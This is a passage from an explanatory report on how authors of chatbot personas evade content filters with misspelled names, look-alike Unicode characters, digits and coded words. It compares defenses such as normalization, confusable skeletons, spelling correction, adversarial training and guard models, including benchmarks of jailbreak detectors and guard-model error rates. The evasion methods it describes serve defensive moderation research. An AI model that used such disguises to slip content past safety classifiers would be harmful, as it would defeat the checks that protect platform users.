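A misspelled name is useful only if visitors can still tell who the character is, and other parts of the persona can help them. Suppose a platform blocks the name of Nora Pell, an invented television weather presenter. An author could call the character "Norra Pel", add a photograph of the presenter, and use her catchphrase, "Rain by four, and you heard it here first", as the greeting. Fans would recognize the face and the catchphrase, but a filter that compares the text with a blocklist would find no match.

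A character's greeting can reveal its fandom without an obvious name, so a check for known names can miss it. Lee and Joseph's software identified fandoms by looking for names associated with them. Two people checked 30 characters in which the software had found no such name and linked half of them to a fandom. They may not have relied on context alone, because some of the 30 may have contained names too rare for the software's list.

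Chatbots on Character.AI can draw information about their character from almost any text field. Kieserman and colleagues created 40 copies of one character and put its age in a single field of each copy, using the tagline, description, greeting and definition for ten copies each. When asked how old it was, the chatbot gave the right age 39 times and refused once. On JanitorAI, by contrast, the model never receives the text in a character's biography.

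The test did not include pictures. A photograph that lets visitors identify Nora Pell may give the chatbot no information. The persona's author would then have to describe her job and manner, or hope that the model recognizes the misspelled name.

Fields can also contradict each other. Graphika describes characters whose text gives an adult age but who look childlike in the picture and in the chatbot's replies. A filter that reads only the stated age would find no violation. The stated age also doesn't determine how the chatbot behaves. Kieserman and colleagues made another 50 copies of their character with different ages in different fields, and no field consistently took priority. The more contradictory ages they added, the more likely the chatbot was to give an age that appeared in none of the fields.

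Harmless text in one field can hide what a persona is for. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls chatbots whose short biographies offered suicide prevention and mental health support, but which drew users into role-play that romanticized suicide. Some creators may have written the biography as cover, while others may have meant it but failed to control the chatbot. A filter that scored the biography would process supportive text in both cases.

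Tags (short labels that help people browse) can carry a meaning that newcomers miss. Graphika found creators using a fan fiction tag, originally a joke in a television comedy, to mark characters with disturbing themes. Creators probably used it to warn people who wanted to avoid such material, and one platform showed an explanation when a user pointed at the tag. Moderators could also use the tag to find those characters. Character.AI gave authors less freedom, because they could choose at most five tags, all from a menu.

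### Finding a persona that the platform's search hides

A platform can block a search term without deleting the personas that match it. Graphika reports that people often find these personas through catalogs, which are independent websites that list a platform's characters and have their own search boxes. A user can search a catalog for a plain phrase such as "eating disorder", even if the platform's own search would reject it, and then open the character on the platform. The persona's author therefore doesn't need to misspell anything for the intended audience to find it.

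Such catalogs are common. Lee and Joseph mention one for Character.AI, with tags and a search function. Su and colleagues listed eight for GPTs in March 2024, with between 10,000 and 798,000 entries each. Most people probably use them for innocent reasons. One of the outside catalogs had 48 categories, which made it easier to find help with legal drafting, for example, than in OpenAI's store, which sorted GPTs into seven topics and "other".

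Outside catalogs and direct links can weaken a penalty that only makes a persona harder to find. At least one GPT catalog accepted links from users as well as copying entries from the official store, so it could presumably list a GPT that the store did not show. On Character.AI, a creator could make a character "unlisted", which kept it out of search results but left it open to anyone with the link. Kieserman and colleagues collected 2,889 unlisted characters, starting from a list of links on the company's own website.

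Creators also advertise directly. Lee and Joseph found greetings in which the creator took requests for new characters or promoted a social media account. Some character pages on Chub AI linked to outside lists of more characters, many of which people could download and run on their own computers. Once someone has downloaded a character file, the platform's checks no longer apply to it.

### What happens after a removal

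Character.AI removed characters based on notorious real people and events after a journalist asked about them, according to Gazetteer SF's *Chatbot service Character.ai takes down school shooting, ‘Diddy party’ simulators*. The company told the publication it moderated characters proactively and in response to reports. Futurism covered a larger removal, in which characters from Harry Potter, *Game of Thrones* and *Looney Tunes* disappeared, some after millions of chats. Character.AI confirmed it had removed a group of characters for violating copyright law or its policies.

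If a character with an ordinarily spelled name is removed, its creator has a good reason to try a different spelling next time. None of the studies of Character.AI compared the names in use before and after a removal, so it is unknown whether creators did this. Kieserman and colleagues came closest, by accident, when they went back to 3,392 randomly chosen characters to complete their data and found that 65 had become inactive. They did not establish whether the company or the creators had taken those characters down, or look for replacements.

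### How strong the evidence is

Graphika's analysts saw altered names on live characters, which is good evidence that such names exist. How common they are is unknown, and the two large collections do not show this as they stand. Lee and Joseph's software ignored any name that appeared in 25 greetings or fewer, which would exclude most unusual spellings, and Kieserman and colleagues did not look for altered names. Both teams offer their data to other researchers, who could search it for near matches to the names of banned people.

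The evidence on motive is weaker. Avoiding a filter is a plausible reason to misspell a notorious name, particularly when the picture shows that the creator knows who the person is. This explanation is much less certain for indirect descriptions, because people writing permitted stories use the same words. Interviews with creators would help, as they did with TikTok users, although people who build forbidden characters may be reluctant to talk.

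There is no direct evidence on how often altered names get past a platform's filter, because outsiders can see the names it accepted but not how many it rejected. If a researcher finds 40 altered names, the success rate is 80% if creators made 50 attempts, but 4% if they made 1,000. The platform may have records of rejected attempts, but none of the companies in these studies has published the numbers.

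A researcher could estimate how often altered spellings evade a platform's filter by submitting pairs of harmless test names, one spelled correctly and one altered, to a platform that had agreed to block those names. A pair would count as an evasion only if the platform rejected the correct spelling and accepted the altered one. The researcher would then have to chat with the saved character to see whether the chatbot recognized the altered name.

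## Can the original wording be restored before the check?

A platform can try to restore disguised wording before it checks the text. It copies what the author saved, converts the copy to ordinary spelling, and runs the filter on the copy. The chatbot still receives the text as the author wrote it. Most of these conversions are mechanical, and each undoes only one kind of change.

Suppose an author disguises "casino" with five changes. They replace the c with the Cyrillic letter es, the a with the wide version used in East Asian typesetting, and the i with the digit 1. They also insert an invisible character after the s and add a second n. The result is five edits away from "casino", where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character or swaps two neighboring ones.

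| Repair | Word afterwards | Edits from "casino" |
|---|---|---|
| None | сａs1nno, plus an invisible character | 5 |
| Remove invisible characters | сａs1nno | 4 |
| Normalize with NFKC | сas1nno | 3 |
| Replace look-alike letters | cas1nno | 2 |
| Replace digits with letters | casinno | 1 |
| Correct the spelling | casino | 0 |

Spelling correction comes last because it involves the most guesswork. After the other repairs, the corrector needs to allow only one edit. If it allowed five, it could turn "marble" into "casino", since the two words differ in five of their six letters.

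### Invisible characters

Unicode marks certain characters as "default ignorable", which means software normally doesn't display them. A program can delete them all in one pass, but every visible change to the text remains.

Some languages need these invisible characters, however. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with an invisible character and "names of" without it. A platform that deleted such characters from the saved text would damage Persian personas. If it deletes them only from the filter's copy, the worst result is that the filter misreads a word. A more careful program keeps the character between letters that need it, in contexts the Consortium specifies, and deletes it between Latin letters.

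### NFC and NFKC

Unicode often has more than one way to store the same character. For example, Ç can be a single code point, or a plain C followed by a code point for the cedilla. The two look the same, but a blocklist search for one misses the other. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines standard forms that remove such differences. One of them, NFC, converts both versions to the single code point.

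NFKC also merges variants of the same character that may look different, such as wide letters, circled numbers, superscripts and the joined "fi" of printed books. In the example, NFKC turns the wide a into an ordinary a, while NFC leaves it unchanged.

Neither form changes the Cyrillic es. Unicode treats it and the Latin c as look-alike letters from different alphabets, so it defines no equivalence between them for NFKC to apply. Merging letters by shape would damage ordinary text. For example, the Cyrillic capital for the sound "v" looks like a B, but its lower-case form doesn't look like a "b". If normalization replaced the capital with a Latin B, converting a Russian word to lower case would produce the wrong letter.

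Plain English letters and digits also stay as they are, so "cas1no" and "cassino" pass through both forms unchanged.

The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly, because it can remove distinctions that matter. For example, it would turn "3¼ cups" in a recipe into "31⁄4 cups". This seldom matters in a copy that only the filter uses, but a platform that saved the normalized text would corrupt the recipe.

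### Look-alikes and skeletons

Unicode Technical Standard 39, the formal name of *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, contains a procedure for comparing look-alikes. It relies on a published list that gives each look-alike a standard character, called its prototype. For text that runs from left to right, the procedure has four steps:

1. Split characters such as "é" into a letter and a separate accent.
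2. Remove the invisible characters.
3. Replace every character with its prototype.
4. Split accented characters again, in case the replacements introduced any.

The result is the text's skeleton, and two strings count as confusable if their skeletons match. The prototype of the Cyrillic letter es is the Latin c, so "casino" spelled with an es has the same skeleton as "casino" spelled with a c. A platform can compare the skeletons of the words in a persona with those of blocked words.

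The Consortium designed the procedure for identifiers such as web addresses, and a skeleton is useful for comparison but not as readable text. The procedure replaces the digit 1 with a lowercase L, so the example word becomes "caslnno" and a later step that replaces digits has no digit left to replace. The standard allows developers to remove mappings from the list if they document the change, so a filter can leave digits unchanged at this stage, as in the table above.

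NFKC should run before the look-alike list. The developer paultendo found in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that the two convert some characters differently. For example, the long s (ſ) of eighteenth-century printing resembles an f, so the look-alike list turns "caſino" into "cafino", while NFKC turns it into "casino".

The list also has gaps. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, the same developer compared images of 12,555 unlisted characters with Latin letters and digits. The 793 characters scored at least 0.7 for similarity, where 1 means identical. Nearly half of them resemble the simple strokes of "l", "i" and "j", and only 21 reached 0.95, so the total probably overstates the danger. Rare characters may also fail as disguises because the chatbot can't identify them, as happened with the unusual digits that Alexander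 and colleagues tested.

### Text in more than one alphabet

Skeletons cause false positives in languages that use other alphabets. The Russian word "сор", which means litter, has the same skeleton as the English word "cop". A filter can avoid this by computing skeletons only for words that mix alphabets, such as one with a Cyrillic es followed by Latin letters.

It would then miss a word written entirely in look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of "scope", which a writer can spell with five Cyrillic letters. The Consortium warns that checking for such words is likely to flag many legitimate strings in both alphabets.

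Legitimate text can also mix scripts. Japanese combines several, so the Unicode Consortium's standard treats them as one writing system. The Chinese word for karaoke ends in the Latin letters "OK". Version 17 of the standard classed such words as mixed-script, but version 18, dated August 2026, no longer does, because it added a category for Chinese characters used with Latin letters.

### Digits in place of letters

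A short table is enough to turn digits back into letters, but some digits can stand for more than one letter. The 1 in "cas1nno" could be an "i" or an "l", so a program has to try both and keep the result closest to a dictionary word.

Restoring the original wording must also leave real numbers unchanged. For example, Old Marten's definition may say that his lighthouse has 112 steps. Converting digits to letters only when they are next to other letters preserves "112", but still turns "MP3" into "MPE".

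### The neighbors of "casino"

The remaining disguise, "casinno", is an ordinary misspelling. A spelling corrector looks for dictionary words a few edits away, and the number of strings within reach grows quickly. The 337 single-slip variants of "casino" counted earlier are the strings one edit away:

- Deleting a letter gives 6.
- Swapping two adjacent letters gives 5.
- Replacing a letter gives 6 × 25 = 150.
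- Inserting a letter gives 7 × 26 − 6 = 176. (The 6 is for doubled letters, which come out the same whether the copy goes before or after the original.)

Most strings one edit away from "casino" aren't words, but they include "casing" and "Cassino", an Italian town. A filter that treated all of them as "casino" would flag a butcher persona who recommends natural casing for sausages and a tour guide persona from Cassino. If the filter allowed two edits, it would also flag "Cassini", the name of a space probe.

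Most correctors reduce this problem by changing only words that aren't in their dictionary, so "casing" stays "casing". But an author can exploit this by writing "casing" for "casino" and mentioning roulette to make the meaning clear to the chatbot.

Personal names are harder to restore because no dictionary contains them all. For example, a platform might block the name of Nora Pell, the invented weather presenter. "Norra Pel" is two edits away, so a filter must allow at least two edits to catch it, but it would then also flag characters called Nora Hill and Dora Bell. The platform could look for a second clue, such as the presenter's job or catchphrase, before rejecting the persona.

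### Correcting deliberate misspellings

Soon after Hosseini and colleagues showed how easily misspellings fooled Perspective, researchers tried repairing the text before it was scored. In *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) took 24 toxic comments and generated 1,000 disguised versions of each at two levels of severity. Their program looked for disguised forms of words on a preset list and restored the plain spelling. After this repair, the average score was within 0.03 of the original for 21 of the 24 comments at the lighter level and 20 at the heavier one. Processing time roughly doubled. However, the word list was built from the same 24 comments, so it contained every word the program needed.

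A corrector without such a list often has several candidates. "Stupd", for example, is one edit from both "stupid" and "stud". Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction*, used the surrounding words to choose. Their program represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar contexts. For a candidate c and the words within p positions of the error, it computes

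dist(c, p) = min ‖Σ a<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub> − v<sub>c</sub>‖² / ‖v<sub>c</sub>‖

Here v<sub>c</sub> is the candidate's vector, the v<sub>i</sub> are the vectors of the nearby words, and the program chooses the weights a<sub>i</sub> to minimize the distance. It does this for p = 1 to 4, divides each result by p so that closer words count more, and adds them up. It then picks the candidate with the smallest total. Next to "stubborn", this should favor "stupid" over "stud".

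Gong and colleagues misspelled the most toxic word in each of 2,380 comments with one or two edits, and Perspective's predicted toxicity fell by 32%. They also altered telltale words in spam, which cut a naive Bayes filter's accuracy from 98% to 72%. Half of the test emails were spam, so a filter that let everything through would have scored 50%.

The program correctly restored 84.0% of the altered words in the comments and 78.6% of those in the spam. The best of three existing spelling tools restored 71.3% and 63.9%. After correction by the program, toxicity scores were closer to the originals than with the other tools, and spam accuracy rose the most, though Gong and colleagues plotted these results without giving numbers. Some comments scored as more toxic than their originals because the program also corrected insults that the original writers had misspelled.

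Correction helped less with real misspellings. In 571 tweets that contained some, it raised recall for racist tweets from 61.7% to 68.1%, but the F1 score for sexist tweets fell from 0.701 to 0.692. One error was changing the abbreviation "nsw" to "new". The earlier tests always altered a word that the filter relied on, while many misspellings in real tweets presumably don't affect the filter's decision.

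### How much mechanical repair recovers

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, added mechanical repairs, but no spelling correction, to a Polish classifier with five categories, including hate and self-harm. Their program replaces Greek and Cyrillic look-alikes, joins spaced-out letters, collapses repeated letters, and turns digits back into letters except in numbers and web addresses. The table shows the classifier's average F1 score across the categories on 520 prompts. It scored 0.496 on the unaltered text.

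| Alteration | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.415 | 0.471 |
| Spaces inside words | 0.409 | 0.485 |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 |
| Accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 |

On average, repair recovered about three quarters of the loss, but only a little over half when the prompts contained a heavy combination of alterations.

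The program doesn't try to put accents back, because removing them loses information. The Polish words "łaska" (grace) and "laska" (walking stick) both become "laska", and only context shows which one the author meant.

Górski and colleagues point out that their program reverses alterations they made themselves, so the results don't show how well it would work against someone who adapts to it. The test also couldn't measure false positives, because all 520 prompts broke the rules.

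### Disguises in Korean and Chinese

Repair rules written for English miss many disguises in other languages. Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, and a writer can change one letter in a block without much effect on the sound. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, sorted Korean disguises into five classes, based on reviews that people had disguised on sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com. They explain most of the classes with rough English equivalents:

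- **Sound.** The writer keeps the pronunciation but changes the spelling, as in "krazy kat".
- **Appearance.** The writer substitutes symbols or letters that look similar.
- **Other languages and scripts.** The writer switches partway through, as in "see you mañana".
- **Order and spacing.** The writer rearranges parts of words, as in "fnuny sentnece", or moves the spaces.
- **Decoration.** The writer scatters symbols and emojis around the words.

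They turned these classes into rules and applied two, three or four classes at a time to 2,294 pairs of sentences, each a toxic sentence and its neutral version. The result, KOTOX, has 6,882 sets of four sentences, with the toxic and neutral versions in both plain and disguised form. A model can learn from the matching sentences to restore the original wording.

Restoring the original wording proved difficult. On a 0-to-100 scale of how much of the original character sequence was recovered, three native speakers averaged 82. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 53 after seeing five examples, and a smaller model, Qwen2.5, scored 36 after training on KOTOX. On 144 real reviews whose writers had disguised the wording, the same training raised Qwen2.5's score from 11 to 22, which is still low.

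For Chinese, *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) proposes comparing words by sound. The study covers online communities for romance games and reports that nearly 40% of the toxic passages on Weibo, a Chinese social network, used some kind of variation. A program would convert Chinese characters to their pronunciation in Latin letters, then check whether the result matches a known vulgar term. This could catch terms that writers disguised with same-sounding characters, but many unrelated Chinese words sound alike, so the filter would need context to avoid false positives.

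### Training on altered text

A platform can also train its filter to recognize disguised words directly. A program alters some of the labeled training examples but keeps their labels, so the filter learns to treat "cas1no" like "casino". This kind of retraining helped most of the hate speech classifiers that Gröndahl and colleagues tested.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect with XLM-R, a multilingual language model already trained to detect toxicity. They trained it further on plain sentences, disguised sentences or both, and tested it on other sentences from the same collection.

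| Further training | F1 on plain text | F1 on disguised text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.793 | 0.568 |
| Plain sentences | 0.951 | 0.537 |
| Disguised sentences | 0.963 | 0.896 |
| Both | 0.962 | 0.881 |

Further training on plain sentences made the model much better at plain text and slightly worse at disguised text. Training on disguised sentences improved its results on both. It also worked far better than trying to restore the original wording, probably because a classifier can recognize an insult without reconstructing the whole sentence. But the same rules produced the training and test sentences, so the score of 0.896 doesn't show how well the model would handle a new kind of disguise.

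*ReCAST* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared training against repair on 1,000 real Chinese text messages that people had labeled as fraud, gambling, pornography or harmless. All the methods in the table used the same 9-billion-parameter model and 30,000 training messages that already included disguised ones.

| Method | Accuracy | Risky messages caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the categories only | 75.8% | 79.2% | 0.67 s |
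| The same, with 20,000 extra disguised messages | 80.6% | 85.1% | 0.68 s |
| Restore the message, then classify it | 83.4% | 86.2% | 1.42 s |
| Learn to restore messages during training | 86.6% | 89.5% | 0.71 s |

In the last method, the model first learns to find the disguised words, identify the type of disguise and write out the restored message. Further training then focuses mainly on naming the category. In use, the model gives only the category, which avoids the delay of a separate repair step.

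This model wrongly flagged only 2.8% of the harmless messages, but none of those messages contained deliberately disguised text. It could therefore have done well partly by treating any disguise as a sign of harm. A model that did this on a persona platform would also penalize harmless uses of "seggs".

Even a classifier trained on altered text can need that text repaired first. Górski and colleagues trained their Polish classifier on text with look-alike characters, typos and digits in place of letters, but it still lost accuracy on look-alikes and digits until they added the repair program.

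### Models that read characters or bytes

Another option is a model that reads single characters or bytes, the small units in which computers store text, instead of tokens. An extra "s" in "casino" adds one unit and leaves the others unchanged, whereas the toy tokenizer described earlier split "cassino" into three pieces.

Look-alike characters remain a problem. In the usual encoding, a Latin c takes one byte and a Cyrillic es takes two, and nothing in those bytes indicates that the letters look the same, so the model has to learn the resemblance from examples.

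Smaller units also require more computation. A full 1,500-character custom instruction is about 313 tokens but at least 1,500 bytes. A standard language model compares every position with every other, so it would make about 23 times as many comparisons with bytes. Some designs reduce this by grouping the bytes. The extra computation matters less for a save-time check, which runs once per edit, than for screening every message.

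What a model learns about characters can matter more than its size. RoCBert, a Chinese model with about 0.1 billion parameters, uses the appearance and pronunciation of characters as well as their meaning. It reached 79.1% accuracy on the messages that Huang and colleagues collected, beating the 9-billion-parameter model that had learned only the categories, but not the one that had also learned to restore messages.

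Górski and colleagues built a very simple classifier that counted words, word pairs and sequences of three to five characters. It scored 0.462 on the unaltered Polish prompts, close to the neural classifier's 0.496. They didn't run it on altered prompts, where the character sequences might have helped more.

### Scoring the original and the repaired text

Repair can remove evidence as well as recover it. "Seggs" is one edit from "eggs", so a spelling corrector that doesn't know the word could turn a sexual reference into breakfast. A blocklist that contained "seggs" would have matched the original. A platform should therefore score both versions and use the higher result:

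score = max(f(original), f(repaired))

Here f is the filter. The simple gambling classifier from earlier scored "casino tonight" 0.73 in plain spelling and 0.12 in disguise. If the repair succeeds, the higher of the two scores is 0.73, and the platform flags the text. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* suggests a similar comparison, flagging posts that trigger the classifier only after a program has expanded their abbreviations.

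Scoring the repaired copy as well as the original produces more false positives. The hypothetical platform in the first section flagged 198 of its 9,900 harmless personas. If the repaired copies triggered flags on another 1% of them, reviewers would have 99 more false alarms. The platform can limit the harm by considering which repair produced the match. A match that appears after removing an invisible character from an English word is strong evidence, because that repair involves almost no guesswork. A match that appears only after spelling correction may come from a persona about the town of Cassino, so it justifies a closer look but not automatic rejection.

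Repair is easy and effective for known mechanical changes. A small table of look-alikes and digits, and a rule that removes full stops between letters, reduce the 131,071 forms of "casino" counted earlier to one. But somebody has to add a rule for each new kind of change, and repair does not raise the low score of a coded word such as "aquarium".

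## Do filters that read for meaning do better?

A filter can catch "aquarium" as code for "casino" only if it takes the text's meaning into account. The filters of this kind that need the least computing power measure how closely a text resembles known violations. Guard models are more capable, and some write out their reasoning before classifying the text. Language models recognize far more coded words than simpler filters do, but guard models also make many mistakes on undisguised text.

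### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a vector like those that Gong and colleagues used for spelling correction, a list of numbers that a model learns from the contexts in which a word appears. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. A cosine of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles, which is read as no similarity.

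Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the first number reflects gambling and the second reflects animals, and a model assigns (0.9, 0.1) to "casino", (0.8, 0.2) to "roulette" and (0.1, 0.9) to "aquarium". The cosine between "casino" and "roulette" is 0.99, so a filter that flags anything above 0.8 catches "roulette", which a blocklist would miss unless someone had listed it. But the cosine between "casino" and "aquarium" is only 0.22, because the model learned from text in which aquariums contain fish. The gamblers' use of "aquarium" as a code word won't change its embedding until someone retrains the model on enough of their writing.

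Many models compute one embedding for a whole passage, so the surrounding words also affect the result. If a persona mentions both "aquarium" and "roulette", the average of the two embeddings has a cosine of 0.71 with "casino", which is closer but still below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would catch this persona, but it would also catch more harmless ones.

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested a similarity check on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 44.8% of which two annotators had labeled as containing coded language. The check compared the posts with a list of known terms and was right 51.5% of the time, which is close to chance. It used Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word the same embedding in every context, so a newer method might do better. Two simple classifiers trained on labeled posts were right about 68% of the time,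 even though the test posts involved different keywords from the training posts.

### Small classifiers and guard models

Comparing prompts with known violations is more useful when violations resemble each other. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, compared 15 defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot break its rules. One defense, LangKit, compares a prompt's embedding with those of known jailbreaks. Zizzo and colleagues also trained several small classifiers on public collections of prompts, then tested every defense on other prompts from those collections and on new collections.

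| Defense | Jailbreaks caught, training collections | Harmless prompts flagged | Jailbreaks caught, new collections | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (looks at single words) | 62% | 0.1% | 40% | 0.0% |
| LangKit (embeddings) | 41% | 1.9% | 65% | 1.6% |
| DeBERTa (small trained classifier) | 96% | 0.4% | 91% | 2.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 (guard model) | 73% | 0.8% | 50% | 2.2% |
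| Granite Guardian 3.0 (guard model) | 92% | 1.9% | 94% | 5.2% |

The rates for harmless prompts are derived from the published recall and precision. Only the random forest and DeBERTa learned from the training collections, so for the other three filters the columns show results from two different tests.

DeBERTa did nearly as well as the best guard model on the new collections and raised fewer false alarms. It also needed much less memory. The small language models that Zizzo and colleagues trained used 371 to 548 megabytes, while the largest model in the comparison used 26 gigabytes. LangKit used only 91 megabytes, and a platform can add newly discovered phrases to LangKit's list of examples without retraining.

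Zizzo and colleagues see two possible explanations for DeBERTa's success. Public collections may represent real jailbreaks well, in which case small classifiers are good enough. Or guard models may cope better with new kinds of attack, but the collections are too narrow to show it. For coded words, the evidence supports the second explanation. On the posts that Firoozfar and colleagues collected, language models with no special training were right 79% to 82% of the time, compared with about 68% for the simple classifiers.

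### How guard models do on plain text

In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) measured how often five guard models erred on undisguised text. Kanwat tested four of them on 600 harmful and 600 harmless texts, and the largest, gpt-oss-safeguard, on 200 of each.

| Guard model | Parameters | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 10.7% | 27.8% |
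| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 37.7% | 15.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 43.5% | 12.0% |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 72.0% | 2.8% |

Every guard that missed more harmful texts than another also flagged fewer harmless ones. Much of the difference between the guards may therefore come from how strict they are, which works like a classifier's threshold. The smallest guard missed the fewest harmful texts, so larger guards did not always catch more.

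On the invented platform with 100 violations among 10,000 personas, Qwen3Guard would catch 89 violations and wrongly flag about 2,750 harmless personas. ShieldGemma would catch 28 and wrongly flag about 280. Real personas might cause fewer false alarms, because some of Kanwat's harmless texts came from collections designed to trigger false alarms in overcautious models. Some misses may also be disagreements over what counts as harmful, since the texts came from several collections with their own definitions.

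Disguises can add to these errors, and researchers have got forbidden text past some commercial guards just by changing its characters.

### What language models know about slang

A guard model can recognize a code word only if it has learned the word or can infer its meaning. *Toward Informal Language Processing* (2024) tested GPT models on slang in subtitles. The models had learned a good deal of slang but needed further training to detect it well. Without that training, they often failed to follow the instructions for marking individual words. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) summarizes GPT-4's 2024 results more favorably, as comparable to those of smaller models trained for the task.

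Fillies and Paschke (2024), in *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, asked GPT-4 to decode the coded terms that researchers had gathered for the TikTok interviews. It decoded 54 of the 68 terms (79.4%), including all 17 words disguised with digits or symbols but only 5 of the 7 ordinary words with a second meaning. When Fillies and Paschke retried the 14 failures with an example sentence for each, GPT-4 decoded 13 of them, which raised the total to 98.5%.

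A filter would probably do worse than GPT-4 did in this test, because each prompt identified the word to decode and the kind of disguise. Fillies and Paschke also revised the prompts until they worked for more than half of the terms in each group. They retried only the terms that GPT-4 had failed to decode, so the test could not show whether a sentence ever misled the model. They suspected that GPT-4 had learned many of the terms from news coverage in 2022 and might do worse on newer ones.

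### Giving the model a guide

Firoozfar and colleagues tested whether newer models could find coded language in posts without being told where it was. The F1 scores were 0.77 for GPT-5.4, 0.79 for DeepSeek V4 and 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the prompt included a guide to eleven ways of hiding a meaning, such as changing the spelling or giving an ordinary word a new sense, the scores rose to 0.84, 0.82 and 0.83 respectively.

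The kind of disguise made a large difference. Without the guide, GPT-5.4 detected 80% of the posts with altered spelling, but 56% of those in which an existing word or sign had taken on a new shared meaning, as "aquarium" has for the gamblers. The guide raised these rates to 94% and 71%. But two of the four older guides lowered GPT-5.4's score, perhaps because they covered too few kinds of disguise.

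On 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps, the same guide raised GPT-5.4's F1 score from 0.50 to 0.67. All three models still scored lower than they had in English.

The guide also caused more false alarms. When GPT-5.4 marked the coded expressions within the English posts, the guide raised its recall from 48% to 62% but lowered its precision from 79% to 71%. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore recommend the guide for early screening, not automatic enforcement. A post that contains coded language also doesn't necessarily break a rule.

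Choosing another model can involve the same trade-off. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), another test on Chinese reviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the largest share of the coded reviews, but Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision.

### Looking up new words

A model's knowledge of slang stops growing when its training ends. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by letting a model search the web. They compiled 974 Chinese expressions that look harmless but have acquired a toxic meaning, such as "Android" for a person of supposedly low status. They then trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B, which they call SeTox, on 1,595 examples. When a word may have a new meaning, SeTox searches for it, reads the results and gives a verdict with an explanation.

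The table shows accuracy on text with ordinary toxicity and the share of 490 harmful sentences with new expressions that each filter caught.

| Filter | Accuracy, ordinary text | Harmful sentences with new expressions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 73.9% | 5.9% |
| Tencent's moderation service | 72.0% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.8% | 77.5% |
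| Qwen3-Max | 92.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| SeTox (Qwen2.5-7B with training and search) | 93.2% | 92.9% |

The language models were almost equally good at detecting ordinary toxicity, but they differed widely on the new expressions. A platform that tested its filter only on familiar insults would not notice if it was weak on new ones. The commercial services did much worse on the new expressions than any of the language models, and the best service, Alibaba's, caught only 26%.

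SeTox caught 31 percentage points more than the model it was built from, but that gain combines the effects of training and search. The training and test sentences probably used different terms, because the 484 harmful training sentences and the 490 harmful test sentences add up to the 974 expressions on the list. Cui and colleagues sorted the expressions by whether Qwen2.5-7B already knew them. The original model caught 71% of the sentences with known expressions and 52% of those with unknown ones. SeTox caught 92% and 94%, so prior knowledge made little difference to its results.

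SeTox wrongly flagged only 2 of 134 harmless sentences. A persona for a fish keeper could be a harder test, because a search might return both the ordinary and coded meanings of "aquarium", and the filter would have to distinguish between them.

The test also favors search. Cui and colleagues added an expression to the list only if Google's top results revealed its toxic meaning, so search could explain every harmful expression in the test. If thirty gamblers used "aquarium" as a private code word, a search for it would return pages about real aquariums and not reveal the coded meaning.

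### Understanding a word without flagging the text

A model that can decode a disguised word may still let the text through. Fillies and colleagues altered COVID-19 misinformation with spelling changes that turn one real word into another, like "casing" for "casino". Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast could still recover most of the original words when a sentence contained five such changes. But about three or four changes stopped them from classifying half of the sentences as misinformation.

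The recovery test specified which words the models had to decode, while the classification test only required them to judge whether the sentence contained misinformation. This is a reason to have a guard model restore altered words before it classifies the text.

When emojis replaced five words in a sentence, Claude and Grok could no longer recover most of the missing words, but they still recognized most of the sentences as misinformation. A filter doesn't have to decode every word if the rest of the sentence makes the violation clear.

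### Harm that the text only implies

A text can also imply something harmful without using any code word. In *Harder to Defend*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write toxic Chinese comments for testing filters, then trained it further to imply the insult instead of stating it. They then disguised the implicit comments in four ways, using similar-sounding characters, swapped characters, traditional characters or emojis.

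They tested two commercial services and five language models, and counted how many of the toxic comments each classed as safe. The table's last column is the average for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B.

| Comments | Missed by all seven filters, on average | Missed by four language models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| Toxic and implicit | 68.4% | 64.1% |
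| Toxic, implicit and rewritten | 69.5% | 65.5% |

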